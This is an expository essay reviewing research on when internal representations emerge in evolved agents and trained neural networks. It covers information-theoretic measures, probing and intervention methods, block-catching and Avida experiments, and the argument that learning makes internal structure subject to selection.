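# When internal representations emerge in evolved and trained systems

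## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Biological evolution and machine learning both produce systems that behave well without anyone designing their insides. Evolution keeps the organisms that survive and reproduce. Machine learning adjusts a program, usually an artificial neural network, until it scores well on some task. Success depends on behaviour alone in both cases. Yet some of these systems develop internal states that stand for things around them, such as the spatial memory that lets a rat find its way through a maze it has explored. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about why such states appear.

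In *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015) argued that no amount of adaptation will produce a representational solution to a task if representation does not help solve it. Critics had complained since the 1980s that connectionism, the study of mind through neural networks, could not account for the representational side of thought. The networks seemed to support this criticism, since even those that handled demanding tasks rarely contained parts that anyone could match to parts of the world. Arnold and colleagues argued that the usual AI tasks, unlike nature, do not select for representational abilities, so the lack of representations in artificial networks is no more surprising than the lack of eyes in a species that evolved in the dark.

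Animals that live in the dark provide their own kind of evidence, but comparing internal representations to eyes assumes that representations are also unlikely to arise without selection. Eyes are complex and take many resources to build, and mutation is very unlikely to produce one by accident. If an internal representation can form with few resources, or as a side effect of something else, it might well appear where nothing selects for it.

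### What evolution and training act on

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Numbers describing the input enter at one end. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, scaled by the weights, and passes on a result. The last units give the output. The activity of the units in between is the network's internal state. Changing the weights changes both that state and the network's behaviour.

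A genetic algorithm changes a network's weights by trial and selection. The experimenter creates a population of networks with random weights, has each one control, for example, a simulated animal, and gives each network a fitness score based on how well the animal does. The algorithm makes more copies of high scorers than of low scorers and adds small random mutations to the copies, without calculating in advance which mutations would help. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of generations.

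Gradient descent starts with a single network and a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones. It calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The change in weight x is −α ∂U/∂x, where U is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. When the task supplies rewards instead of correct answers, training adjusts the weights to increase the expected reward. Fitness, reward and training loss are all forms of measured performance, the score on which selection or training acts.

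Evolution and gradient descent can change a network's weights in similar ways. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a simple evolutionary scheme that mutates a single network rather than a population. Each mutation adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the mutation is kept. If the loss rises by ΔU, the mutation is kept with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes harmful mutations less likely to survive. Because mutations that lower the loss survive more often than those that raise it, the weights tend to drift towards lower loss. For very small mutations, the average drift is exactly gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2.

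That proof doesn't extend to large populations, or to mutations that add units and connections, so a finding about evolved networks may still fail for trained ones. But it makes clear what evolution and training have in common. In both, only the loss determines whether a change survives, and two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, whatever their internal structure. An obvious objection to the idea of selection for representation is therefore that selection depends only on what a system does, not on how it does it. Arnold and colleagues answer this objection by appealing to learning. Separately, internal structure can influence the process without affecting the current loss, because the current weights determine which behaviours are one small step away.

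### What counts as a representation

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something in the environment and helps to guide behaviour. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine learning researchers use the word much more broadly, for any intermediate activity in a network. By that definition, the claim of Arnold and colleagues would be false, because every network with a hidden layer would have representations before training began.

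To represent something, a state must carry information about it, but that isn't enough. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines carrying information as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire less surprising. By this definition almost everything carries information about something, since almost everything correlates with something. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates by the map bases their turns on the street layout, so the map represents the streets for them. It doesn't represent the ink supply for them, because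 nothing they do depends on it. Using the map to soak up spilled milk wouldn't make it a representation either, since that use depends on the paper and not on what the map is about.

Harding adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a language model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state normally tracks parts of speech and is wrong here.

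What about a state that simply copies the input? Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, take the case of a digital camera. Its internal state matches the scene in front of it point by point, but the match merely translates what the sensor received, and nothing the camera does later depends on what the picture shows. To exclude such cases they define representation as the information that internal states M share with the environment E over and above what the sensors S currently supply:

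R = I(E : M | S)

In a camera, S completely determines M, so M adds no information once S is known, and R is zero. Suppose instead that an agent is watching a falling block, and its sensors would currently read the same whether the block was drifting left or right. If the two directions are equally likely and the agent's internal state preserves the direction from an earlier glimpse, R is one bit.

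This measure is stricter than the definition above because it excludes internal states that are fully determined by the sensors. A cell of this kind that responds to a vertical line now in view adds nothing to R, even if the animal acts on its signal. The measure is also looser, because it counts a memory that no action ever depends on. Marstaller and colleagues address this looseness indirectly, by checking whether R rises along with fitness. The exclusion remains a problem, so an R of zero shows only that the internal state holds nothing beyond the present input.

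### Brooks and intelligence without representation

Much competent behaviour needs no such surplus. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI had gone wrong by putting a central processor, full of symbols describing the world, between perception and action. He proposed instead the subsumption architecture, which is built from layers that each produce a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. Each layer connects directly to the world and to the other layers, and none keeps a general description of the surroundings.

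A serious argument against stored descriptions is that they take effort to build and go out of date when the world changes, whereas a fresh look takes little effort and is current. The simplest design that relies on fresh looks is a reactive policy, a rule that maps current sensor input straight to action with no memory. Brooks's robots achieved roughly the competence of insects without a central model, so the fact that a system copes is not enough to infer that it has a representation. Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents on a block-catching task, but even they concede that it is hard to tell from the task alone whether it requires internal representation, because an agent that can move may get a better view instead of remembering the last one.

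Arnold and colleagues reply that Brooks's programme stalled. They argue that each added layer made the next harder to design, and that the programme succeeded only on problems that are not "representation-hungry", the philosopher Andy Clark's term for problems that require past information or context missing from the present input. This condition is called partial observability, meaning that the current input does not reveal everything that matters for the next action. The reply seems right, but it does not refute Brooks's point about tasks where the input does reveal everything that matters. Brooks and Arnold and colleagues would predict much the same thing on those tasks, but they disagree about how much of natural intelligence consists of them.

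### Specific and fuzzy correspondence

Arnold and colleagues ask how far one can point to a part of a system and say what it stands for, which is a more demanding test than whether the system has information that guides its behaviour. The correspondence is specific when identifiable parts of the system match identifiable parts of the environment, as when one nerve cell responds selectively to vertical lines and another to horizontal lines. It is fuzzy when each part helps to handle many features of the environment and many parts share in handling each feature. Some of the networks that Arnold and colleagues evolved had fuzzy correspondences. These networks learned to predict the actions of a partner whose hidden "mental state", a short string of bits, stayed fixed throughout. They predicted well, but the researchers found no clear encoding of the individual bits.

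A fuzzy network can still represent its partner, since its internal state as a whole may carry information about the partner and guide the prediction. The claim therefore has a modest version, that representations arise at all, and an ambitious version, that they come in cleanly separated parts. Evidence for the modest version gives little support to the ambitious one.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a part. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that the vehicles of representation in a network are generally neither single neurons nor sets of neurons. They may be directions, which are weighted combinations of activity across many units. A correspondence that looks fuzzy neuron by neuron can look specific after the coordinates are rotated, just as a north-east road mixes north and east on one grid but follows a single axis on another. Many older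 reports of fuzzy correspondence looked at individual units, so they do not rule this out.

### How researchers look for representations

The most common tool is a probe, a simple model trained to read a property of the environment from a network's internal activity. The experimenter records the activity h for many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, and fits a formula such as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights, without changing the network. If the probe then predicts the property on inputs it was not trained on, the activity contains that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe can fail either because the information is absent or because the probe is too simple to extract it.

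Making the probe more powerful creates the opposite problem, because a large enough probe could learn to compute the property from almost any trace of the input. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, often linear, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defends this restriction as a guard against trivial results. Researchers also run controls, such as training a probe on shuffled labels. Even with controls, they must choose the property beforehand, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) counts among the method's built-in limits. A probe for tense, for example, will never reveal that the network tracks a property nobody thought of.

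The more serious gap is between the information a network contains and the information it uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the ready-made numerical codes for words that the networks started with. When random codes replaced them, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. In a separate synthetic task, probes also beat chance on properties that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise.

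Information arose in the networks without a benefit, but this does not refute the claim about representations, because nothing in the experiment shows that the networks' judgements depended on that information.

An intervention tests whether behaviour depends on an internal state by changing that state and observing the result. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a simple case in which researchers find the state that seems to mark the word "these" as plural, edit it to singular, and check whether the language model becomes more likely to continue with "apple" than with "apples". Researchers can also copy the state produced by one input into the network while it processes another, then check whether the output changes as it should if the state has the content they attribute to it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared such swaps with probes on the same network and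 found that the swaps were far more discriminating and that only a few locations held the information in a way that affected the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) measured the difference in a language model, using a probe for truthfulness and breaking the model's activity down into separate features. The features most aligned with the probe and those that mattered most to the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

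Interventions can mislead too. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave language models yes-or-no questions about made-up worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe of the models' internal states recovered the answer supported by the stated evidence about 97% of the time, but the models' own answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. In one model, erasing the relevant direction removed 96% of the difference between its outputs for paired questions with cause and effect swapped, which suggests that the model uses that direction. Yet pushing the state along it barely changed the yes-or-no answers. Replacing the entire state at that layer with one from a matched, commonsense question corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers, but this also replaced everything else in the state, so the success cannot be credited to any one piece of content. An edit may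 therefore fail because it is too narrow or succeed because it changes more than the content being tested. It can also push a network into a state that it would never reach on its own.

A different approach compares patterns of similarity. The researcher presents the same items to two systems, perhaps a network and a human brain, and makes a table for each system showing how similar its internal responses are to every pair of items. If each system responds similarly to a dog and a cow but quite differently to a car, the two tables will match. This method doesn't require pairing neurons with units. But a match doesn't show what causes it. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) points out that dogs and cows are both animals, both natural objects and more similar in size. They also share a rough shape. *Geometry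 matters* (2025) cites work in which networks that rely on texture appeared to resemble human vision, which relies on shape.

Similarity patterns in a system's internal activity also do not show whether the system uses the information, and the task need not determine them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) showed that a simple network can keep the same output while its hidden activity takes almost any arrangement, including one that traces the outline of an elephant. The most defensible working standard for claims about representation is therefore the one *Representation biases* (2025) adopts from neuroscience, which requires that the information can be decoded reliably and that the state carrying it has a causal effect on what the system does.

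### Three readings of the claim

Even when a state meets this standard, explaining why it arose requires comparing systems that adapted with the supposed benefit to systems that adapted without it. What the comparison should show depends on how one interprets the claim.

Arnold and colleagues' slogan, read as a statement of necessity, means that no representation arises without a benefit. A single clear case of a representation that guides behaviour but improves nothing would count against it. They defend a more careful claim, that there is a pressure towards representation, which is compatible with exceptions. Their detailed theory concerns selection for learning, meaning selection for systems that are good at changing their behaviour within a lifetime, and they expressly allow that correspondence can occur without such selection.

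Read as a statement of sufficiency, the claim is that representation will arise wherever it is beneficial. This is a much riskier prediction, and Arnold and colleagues decline to make it. They note that representational solutions carry overhead, and that selection for processing that is fast or uses few resources may outweigh the gain. Mutation or gradient descent may also fail to find the useful arrangement, even if it would score better than anything the process has reached so far.

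A causal version of the claim has to specify which kind of benefit makes representations arise. The benefit could be a better training score, better generalisation (performance on new cases, which the training score does not include), or faster learning later, when the environment changes. Faster learning matters most in Arnold and colleagues' theory, but whether it counts towards measured performance depends on the set-up. If a genetic algorithm scores agents over a lifetime in which they must learn, quick learners have higher fitness. If gradient descent trains a network on a fixed set of examples, how easily the network could later learn something else has no effect on the loss. Selection could therefore explain an internal structure in an evolved agent, while the same structure in a trained network could remain unexplained.

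The claim is harder to refute when "benefit" is defined broadly. Almost any representation helps with something, so a researcher who finds the representation first can always pick a benefit to match. A fair test requires naming the benefit before looking for the representation, then checking whether the score that drove the adaptation included that benefit.

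## Agents evolved on tasks that need memory

Tasks that require memory provide the most direct test of whether representations emerge when they are useful. An agent can't solve such a task without storing information, so researchers know that storing it improves fitness before they look inside the agent. They can evolve initially random networks on the task and check whether the networks' internal states come to carry information about the world.

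### Tasks that reactive policies can and cannot solve

A reactive policy always responds to the same sensor reading in the same way, so it seems bound to fail when one reading calls for different actions at different times. For example, a driver may have to turn left or right at a junction depending on a sign a mile back. The sign is out of sight at the junction, so a driver with no memory can apparently only guess.

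But the driver could move into the left or right lane on passing the sign, and then turn whichever way the lane leads. The car's position then shows which way to turn, so the driver doesn't have to remember the sign. Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues found something similar in simulated agents in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* (2005). Their agents sorted objects while moving around and sensing them. Agents with an internal memory used it to deal with ambiguous readings. Agents without one dealt with them by using the environment as an external memory, and could even act on stimuli that were no longer present.

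A task therefore requires internal memory only if a reading is ambiguous and the agent cannot act so that its later readings differ. This is hard to judge from a description of the task. Theorems establish whether some idealised tasks require memory, but in simulated evolution the usual evidence is that memoryless agents do worse.

### What R measures

The measure R of Marstaller and colleagues is equal to a difference between two uncertainties:

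R = I(E : M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

The first term is the uncertainty about the environment E given the sensors S, and the second is the uncertainty about E given both S and the internal state M.

Take again the block that is equally likely to be drifting left or right while the sensors reveal nothing about which. The first term is then 1 bit, and a perfect copy of the direction leaves no uncertainty, so R is 1 bit. If the copy is right only 75% of the time, whichever way the block is going, the remaining uncertainty is

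−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bit

and R is about 0.19 bit. A memory that is right three times out of four thus holds less than a fifth of the information in a perfect one. A memory that is right half the time holds none, so its R is 0, like a camera's.

An internal state that is always wrong about the direction also has an R of 1 bit, because anyone who knew this could work out the correct direction, even if the rest of the network cannot.

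R also includes information that appears only when the internal state and the sensors are combined. A record of where the block was a moment ago may not indicate its direction by itself, but together with the block's present position it does. In the equivalent formula R = I(E : M) − I(E : M : S), the last term is the information shared by all three variables. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, note that this term is usually negative, so R is usually larger than I(E : M), the information shared between internal states and the world.

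A high R can be misleading when the world is too regular. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) describes agents that evolved to cross a maze without sensors, by memorising a sequence of actions. They failed completely when they started from a slightly different place. As long as the maze and the starting point stay fixed, each stage of the sequence coincides with a place in the maze, so the internal state carries information about location and R is above zero, even though the agent is only tracking its progress through the sequence. To distinguish this from tracking location, an experimenter has to change the starting point.

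### Agents that catch falling blocks

Marstaller and colleagues calculated R for agents that evolved to catch small blocks (two squares wide) and avoid large ones (four squares wide). The agent moves left or right along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid that wraps around at the sides. A block moves one square down and one square sideways at each step and lands after 20 steps. The agent has four upward-facing sensors, two on each side of a two-square-wide blind spot, and each sensor is on when part of the block is above it.

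These sensors can produce eight patterns, and only three of them reveal the block's size. No single pattern shows which way the block is moving. According to Marstaller and colleagues, agents can do the task only by using memory, though they don't show the data. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), which used related block-catching tasks, also treats some internal memory as necessary for telling the block's direction. The need for memory would be easy to check, because a reactive agent here is just a table that assigns one of three moves to each of the eight patterns, and there are only 3⁸ = 6,561 such tables to try.

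The experiment compared two kinds of 16-node network, each with four sensors, two motors and ten internal nodes. The first was an artificial neural network whose wiring evolved along with its weights. The second was a Markov brain, in which every node is on or off and small logic gates, each reading up to four nodes, set the nodes' next states. Marstaller and colleagues ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with populations of 100 networks and 10,000 generations per run. Every network faced all 80 combinations of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions. Each correct decision multiplied a network's score by 1.1 and each mistake divided it by 1.1, so a network that got one more block right had about 21% more offspring on average.

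To calculate R, the researchers reduced the world to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was on, which side the block was on, how big it was, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this list reflects their own view of what matters and leaves out some of what an agent might know.

Of the 200 runs with Markov brains, 18 reached perfect fitness. None of the neural networks did, although the best made 77 of 80 decisions correctly and fitness was still improving when the runs ended. Average R rose over the generations in both kinds of agent and ended higher in the Markov brains. Among the final Markov brains, the fitter ones tended to have higher R, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero.

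The evolved memories were short. In both kinds of network, internal states carried more information about the world two steps earlier than at the same moment or three steps earlier. This fits the task, because an agent must see a block at least twice to tell which way it is moving and must then act quickly.

To test whether the agents used this information, Marstaller and colleagues measured how well the latest sensor reading predicted the next movement. In the Markov brains, the prediction improved at first and then got worse, while the variety of movements stayed about the same, so internal states increasingly controlled movement. The neural networks' movements remained predictable from their sensors. The Markov brain result is good evidence that something inside those agents guided their behaviour, but it isn't evidence about which content did so, because the researchers did not change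 the stored direction or size to see whether the agent then misjudged the block.

### Why R and fitness can come apart

Marstaller and colleagues suggest that their neural networks struggled because each node could only add up weighted inputs and squash the total, which makes it hard to store anything, whereas logic gates form memories easily. The follow-up by Hintze and colleagues makes this explanation look incomplete, because networks that use weighted sums also evolved to perform perfectly. They evolved 400 populations of each of three kinds of network on a slightly different version of the task, with 64 starting conditions. Perfect agents emerged in 154 populations of Markov brains, 130 of ordinary recurrent networks (which feed the activity of ten nodes back in as input at the next step) and 64 of LSTMs (which have built-in memory cells).

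R rose over the generations in the successful populations, but only slightly in the recurrent networks. Marstaller and colleagues mention, without giving the data, that in an earlier experiment of theirs, neural networks with fixed wiring gained fitness while R stayed roughly constant. The more likely explanation is that I(E : M | S) was already above zero in the first generation, since feedback connections carry traces of past inputs forward whether or not the network uses them. Hintze and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks probably hold some information from the start but must evolve to use it. The networks with fixed wiring may instead have improved without needing memory.

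If so, we don't need a benefit to explain why the information exists, as with the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained, which contained information about tense that didn't help them. An unused trace does not yet guide behaviour, though, so it isn't a representation. The claim that no representation arises without a benefit can still hold, provided that selection is meant to explain how a trace comes to control behaviour rather than why the trace exists.

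The results give less support to the claim that representation arises wherever it is beneficial. All 200 populations of Markov brains faced the same task and could benefit equally from memory, but 182 fell short of a perfect score. *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015) reports that populations that miss the optimum on this task usually get stuck at about 80% of maximum fitness. Many agents in the 182 populations may well have had some memory, but the benefit of better memory was not enough to make it evolve within 10,000 generations.

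The block experiments help identify which benefit is responsible because memory improves the score that selection acts on. But they have no comparison group that evolved on a version of the task where memory didn't help, so a rise in R could partly be a side effect of networks becoming larger or more connected.

Perfect agents also differed in how they distributed information across their nodes. Hintze and colleagues measured how much information each node carried about the block's size, position and direction, and how much these overlapped. The overlap between two features is the smaller of their two values, and a node's total is the sum over all pairs. For example, a node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about position and 0.3 about size has overlaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. A node that carries information about only one feature has a total of zero. The Markov brains kept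 information in relatively few places, while the LSTMs and especially the recurrent networks "smeared" it across many nodes.

All of these agents had perfect scores, so the task did not select for specific correspondence over fuzzy correspondence. The smeared networks were more vulnerable when Hintze and colleagues added random errors to the sensors, but the agents had evolved without such errors, so robustness to them had never affected fitness. The measure also treats each node separately, so a tidy arrangement along combinations of nodes would still look smeared.

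### Agents that sort shapes

The block task is a modified version of one in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), where the cognitive scientist Randall Beer reached a much more sceptical conclusion. He analysed an agent that evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The shapes fell straight down, and the agent sensed their distance with seven rays. Five fully interconnected internal neurons linked these sensors to two motor neurons. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in its evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It first centred itself under the object and then scanned back and forth. It made smaller and smaller swings under a circle until it was in position to catch it, but made a large movement away from a diamond.

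Beer looked for circle and corner detectors inside this agent and found none. The agent's behaviour depended on the object's width, but no combination of internal neurons seemed to represent width. Beer also found no clear neural sign of the "decision" to catch or avoid. The internal neurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial, and what they did depended on where the agent was and what it sensed next. Beer concluded that their activity was better understood as shaping an ongoing interaction than as coding features of the object.

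A more general argument supports this conclusion. Beer points out that any system with an internal state can respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions if the state changes slowly enough. People often infer representations from this behavior, but Beer notes that every physical system has internal states, and calling them all representations would explain nothing.

That argument is right, but it counts against some definitions of representation more than others. Much of what Beer looked for and didn't find was specific correspondence, so the internal neurons as a group could still hold a fuzzy representation of the shape.

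The task may also explain the lack of representations. Beer concedes that the object is always in the agent's field of view, so an internal state may have too little to stand in for. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, tested this by building similar agents and counting an internal state as a representation only if it stood in for something. The first experiment found no representations, but agents with no internal states at all could perform well. Mirolli then made the task more representation-hungry with a simple change, and this time the agents' internal states qualified as representations.

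The block experiments lack this comparison. Agents that could have developed representations didn't do so when memoryless agents performed well, but did when the task demanded more. This supports the idea that representations emerge when they benefit the agent, although two versions of one task are a narrow basis for a general rule. The definition of representation also contributes to the result, because an internal state that "stands in" for something is easier to identify when that thing is absent from the senses. A task in which everything relevant is visible will therefore tend to yield few representations of this kind.

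Other evolved agents have developed informative internal states even though their sensors provided a good deal of information. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes small wheeled robots with a simulated battery, which recharged when they drove over a black patch in one corner. Each trial lasted 150 cycles of sensing and moving, but a full battery lasted only 50. Fitness depended only on wheel speed and distance from the walls, so returning to the patch helped only indirectly, because a robot with a flat battery could gain no more fitness. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely and returned to the patch with about 10% of their charge left.

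Floreano and Keller attribute this timing to an internal representation that combined location with battery level, and compare it to the activity of neurons that track place and heading in the rat brain. But the robots had a battery sensor, a floor sensor and two light sensors that helped them find a lamp behind the patch, so their internal states may have been used more to combine current readings than to preserve old ones.

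The same caution applies to *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* (2026), a study of agents that steer as a group. More orderly groups had controllers with simpler, more linear outputs but more complex activity in the hidden layer, and this complexity correlated with structured variation in what the agents sensed. The correlation does not show that the agents retained anything once their sensor readings had changed.

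### A program that counts its steps

The agents so far had memories that were hard to interpret, but Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, traced an agent's memory instruction by instruction. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program could earn a bonus by following a path of food squares, some of which carried a cue to turn. The bonus doubled with every new square on the path, and a step off the path cancelled one doubling. Since a program could detect the end of the path only by stepping beyond it, the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to take one step past the end and then stop.

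One of their 50 populations did better. On paths with right turns, its evolved program counted steps and turned back just before the end, so it never left the path. A loop of 16 instructions added one to a stored number at each step, and the program exited the loop when the number reached 128, after 127 steps. The right-turn paths on which it had evolved all had 127 steps after the third turn.

The stored number is clearly a representation, at least on these paths. It carries information about distance travelled that the current square does not provide, and the program's behaviour depends on it. When the researchers disabled the instruction that adds one, the program missed the second turn, wandered for a couple of steps and stopped.

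The program took its target of 128 from the position of one of its own instructions, which happened to be the 128th, rather than from measuring a path. When Grabowski and colleagues extended a familiar path, the program therefore turned back too early. Its count was right, but the path length built into its code was out of date. It also failed to reproduce on unfamiliar paths. On left-turn paths, the same loop counted rotations instead of steps, so what the number stood for depended on the kind of path.

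The researchers say they did not select for counting and were surprised to see it. Counting still had a benefit, because avoiding the step off the end doubled the bonus. But the parts of the counter appeared long before that benefit did. A sequence that would later make the loop respond to turn cues was complete by about generation 360 and gave no immediate advantage. Another part arose around generation 1,570 through three simultaneous mutations, which lowered fitness to about 97% of the parent's. A later change to the instruction that followed them made the program run nearly four times as fast. The program mastered right-turn paths only around generation 9,625, when an inserted instruction pushed the crucial instruction into position 128.

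The counter's benefit explains why it persisted once it worked, but not why its early parts appeared or survived. The other 49 populations evolved different strategies on the same paths, so the outcome also depended heavily on chance.

### Rewarding R directly

Useful memory requires at least two things: something must store the information, and something else must act on it. A mutation that provides only the first leaves behaviour unchanged, so selection on performance does nothing to preserve it. Schossau and colleagues tried to overcome this by rewarding stored information whether or not the agent used it. They evolved Markov brains on the block task with the fitness formula

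fitness = 1.1^α × (R / R_max + 1)

where α is the agent's performance and R_max is the highest possible value of R. An agent with the maximum R would thus have twice the fitness of an equally successful agent with none.

Over 128 runs of 10,000 generations, populations with this extra reward adapted faster and ended with higher average performance than populations selected on performance alone. This suggests that ordinary selection had been losing mutations that could have become useful later. But the researchers tested eight measures as extra rewards, including R, and five of them helped. The largest improvements came from rewarding longer genomes and sparser connections, neither of which measures information about the world. Rewarding R may have worked partly by keeping populations from settling too early on a mediocre solution.

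Schossau and colleagues also selected for R alone, ignoring how many blocks the agents caught. R rose, which is unsurprising because the stored information was itself what they selected for. They note that an agent can have information about an approaching threat and fail to respond, or do well using only its sensors. Selection on behaviour favours information only once the agent acts on it, so a new memory is more likely to evolve when the network's wiring already preserves traces of the past.

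## How selection on behaviour can shape internal structure through learning

The block task rewarded memory but not any particular arrangement of it. Why, then, would evolution or training favour a system whose parts match the parts of its environment?

### The black-box objection

Arnold and colleagues take up the strongest reason to think it never would, which treats cognition as a black box. The argument runs as follows:

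1. Selection acts on behaviour, and the structure that produces the behaviour is invisible to it.
2. Many different structures produce the same behaviour.
3. Therefore selection cannot favour a representational structure over the others.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since countless computer programs can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The first is not quite true, because two structures that give identical responses may differ in speed or energy use, and selection acts on those differences too. But this selection doesn't favour representational solutions, because they carry overhead.

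Dickins (2003), in *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?*, uses the second premise to argue against the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who claim that natural selection gave the human mind many specialised parts. Their main evidence is a card puzzle in which people check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". People usually do badly when the rule is abstract and much better when breaking it would mean cheating on a social contract. Cosmides and Tooby infer that the mind has a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Dickins replies that the experiment measures what people do, and that many different internal procedures could produce this behaviour.

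Dickins gives the example of tit-for-tat, the strategy of repaying cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal. An animal might play it using a dedicated mechanism for social exchange, or it might just register rewards and punishments and associate them with the circumstances in which they occur. We can use evolutionary theory to work out how good the strategy is, but we can't infer from that which mechanism the animal has.

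Dickins's argument concerns what researchers can infer from behaviour, while the black-box objection concerns what selection can bring about. Selection might strongly favour one structure even if nobody could identify it by watching the animal. Arnold and colleagues agree with Dickins that no sequence of actions strictly proves that a representation is present. To answer the black-box objection, they need to show how internal structure affects fitness.

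### How learning makes structure matter

Their route goes through learning, which they define using mappings. A behaviour B assigns a response to each stimulus:

B : S → R

Learning, B′, takes a stimulus and the current behaviour and returns an updated behaviour:

B′ : (S, B) → B

The environment, E, maps in the other direction, from responses to stimuli, because what an agent does affects what it senses next. Each mapping also needs a physical implementation, which Arnold and colleagues write in lower case. The structure that produces behaviour B is b, the structure that does the learning is b′, and the physical environment is e. Many different b produce the same B, so the objection is correct on this point.

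If the environment never changes, selection favours correct behaviour (B) and an internal structure (b) that produces it using few resources. Nothing else about b matters. If the environment changes within a lifetime, in ways regular enough to learn, selection also favours good learning. Learning works by modifying b, and some structures are much easier to modify than others. A mutation that makes b easier to modify will therefore improve learning and raise fitness, even if it leaves current behaviour unchanged. Selection can act on such differences in b over a lifetime, though they have no effect on behaviour at first, because they affect which behaviours the animal can learn next.

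This answers the objection, but it shows only that selection can prefer some structures to others. Arnold and colleagues need a further step to explain why the preferred structure should mirror the environment. When one feature of the environment changes, such as the position of a food source, the best responses to many stimuli may change at once. If b has a part that corresponds to that feature and plays a similar role, learning can correct all of those responses by changing that part, instead of having to find many separate corrections. Arnold and colleagues compare this to programming. Code that other people will have to modify needs a cleaner structure than code written for one fixed job on one device, which can exploit the device's quirks, even if the cleaner code runs more slowly.

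The further step is less secure because it requires an environment that tends to change one feature at a time, and a learning process that finds small changes more easily than large ones. Arnold and colleagues claim only that learning without correspondence is impractical, not impossible. Their very broad definition of learning also includes any memory that affects behaviour, however brief, so the agents that caught falling blocks count as learners. Some of those agents reached perfect scores with smeared information, which suggests that learning in this broad sense puts little pressure on a system to develop specific correspondence.

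### A picture made of pieces

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task based on a picture. The environment gives the organism the coordinates of a point, and the organism earns a reward for correctly saying whether the picture is closer to black or white there. The correct answers for all the points form a black-and-white image, which is the target behaviour.

One organism, x, builds this image from four square tiles laid side by side. Another, y, builds it by overlapping three pieces of different shapes, which is also how the environment's picture is made. The two images are identical, so x and y earn the same rewards. If anything, y is slightly worse off, because its overlapping pieces use more material.

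Then the shapes in the environment shift a little. Organism y can match the new picture by sliding its pieces, but x would have to cut up its tiles. A third organism, z, might have tiles that happen to suit the new picture perfectly, so y isn't the best design for either the old picture or the new one. Its only advantage is that it can easily change from matching one to matching the other, which is useful only if it can learn.

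Loose pixels could also match any picture, but finding the right arrangement would take far longer. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, and an organism with loose pixels has to search all of them. Three known shapes, each in one of 400 positions and stacked in any order, can make at most 6 × 400³ images, or about 384 million. A reward that shows only whether an answer was right provides at most one bit of information. The organism with loose pixels therefore needs 400 answers to be sure of the whole picture, while one with the three shapes needs at least 29.

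Arnold and colleagues compare y to a Battleship player who knows the number and sizes of the ships. The owner of the pixels is like a player who knows nothing about the ships, and x and z are like players with false beliefs about them. So a structure that mirrors how the environment changes is a kind of prior knowledge, and it helps only as long as the environment keeps changing in that way.

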